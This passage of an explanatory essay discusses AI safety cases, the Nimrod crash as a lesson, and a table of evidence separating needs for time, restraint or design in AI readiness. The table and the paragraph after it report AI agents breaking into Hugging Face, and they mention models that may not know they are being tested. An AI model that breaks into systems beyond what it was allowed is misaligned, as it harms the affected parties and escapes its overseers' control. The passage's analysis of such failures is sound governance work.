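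A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the people responsible for its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for so long. They missed a serious fire hazard that had been there for decades. AI developers face the same temptation to assume their systems are safe, and competition makes it stronger. Regulators could reduce it by paying a separate team to argue that the system is dangerous.

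A safety case would let the Statement's expert panel vote on each claim separately, instead of reporting a general feeling about superintelligence. But a developer can argue only about its own system. Someone else would have to show that courts could stop the owner from misusing the system, or that hospitals could withstand attacks using a stolen copy.

### Evidence that would separate time, restraint and design

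If the main condition for readiness is the one where extra effort would do the most good, the causes of failures help identify it. If organisations have good defences but haven't learned to use them, they need time. If developers know what precautions to take but abandon them for fear of rivals, they mainly need restraint. If a system does something harmful that nobody asked for, better design would help most.

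| Observation | What it favours | Has anyone made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations fail to use defences they have, and improve with practice | Time | In part. Many leave known flaws unfixed for months, but it is unclear how much practice with AI helps |
| Countries that have regulated weak AI for longer cope better with stronger AI | Time | No. Most of the institutions date from 2023 or later |
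| Developers drop precautions because rivals may not take them | Restraint | Yes. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI's framework allows for something similar |
| Risk falls faster during a pause than it would have otherwise | Restraint | Not yet. The pauses of 2026 were short and had nothing to compare them with |
| An AI does serious harm that neither its developer nor its user wanted | Design | Yes, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face |
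| A safety method works on far more capable models, including when they don't know they are being tested | Design | No. Some methods have carried over to models a few times larger, but only in tests |
| An obedient AI does great harm on its owner's orders | Restraint, or laws that bind the owner | Only on a small scale, in attacks that people carried out with AI |

The same event can be evidence for more than one condition. The break-in at Hugging Face was a failure of design, but a company with no rivals might have spent longer securing the test. To separate the two explanations, investigators would need to know whether OpenAI's staff proposed stronger precautions beforehand and, if so, why the company did not adopt them.

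The effect of a pause would be easier to measure. A company could have outside testers examine the same model before and after the pause, using tests the company's staff had not seen, and publish both results. It could also compare the improvement with what it achieved in an equally long period of normal work. Anthropic could still do this, because it does not plan to start its delayed training run until January 2027.
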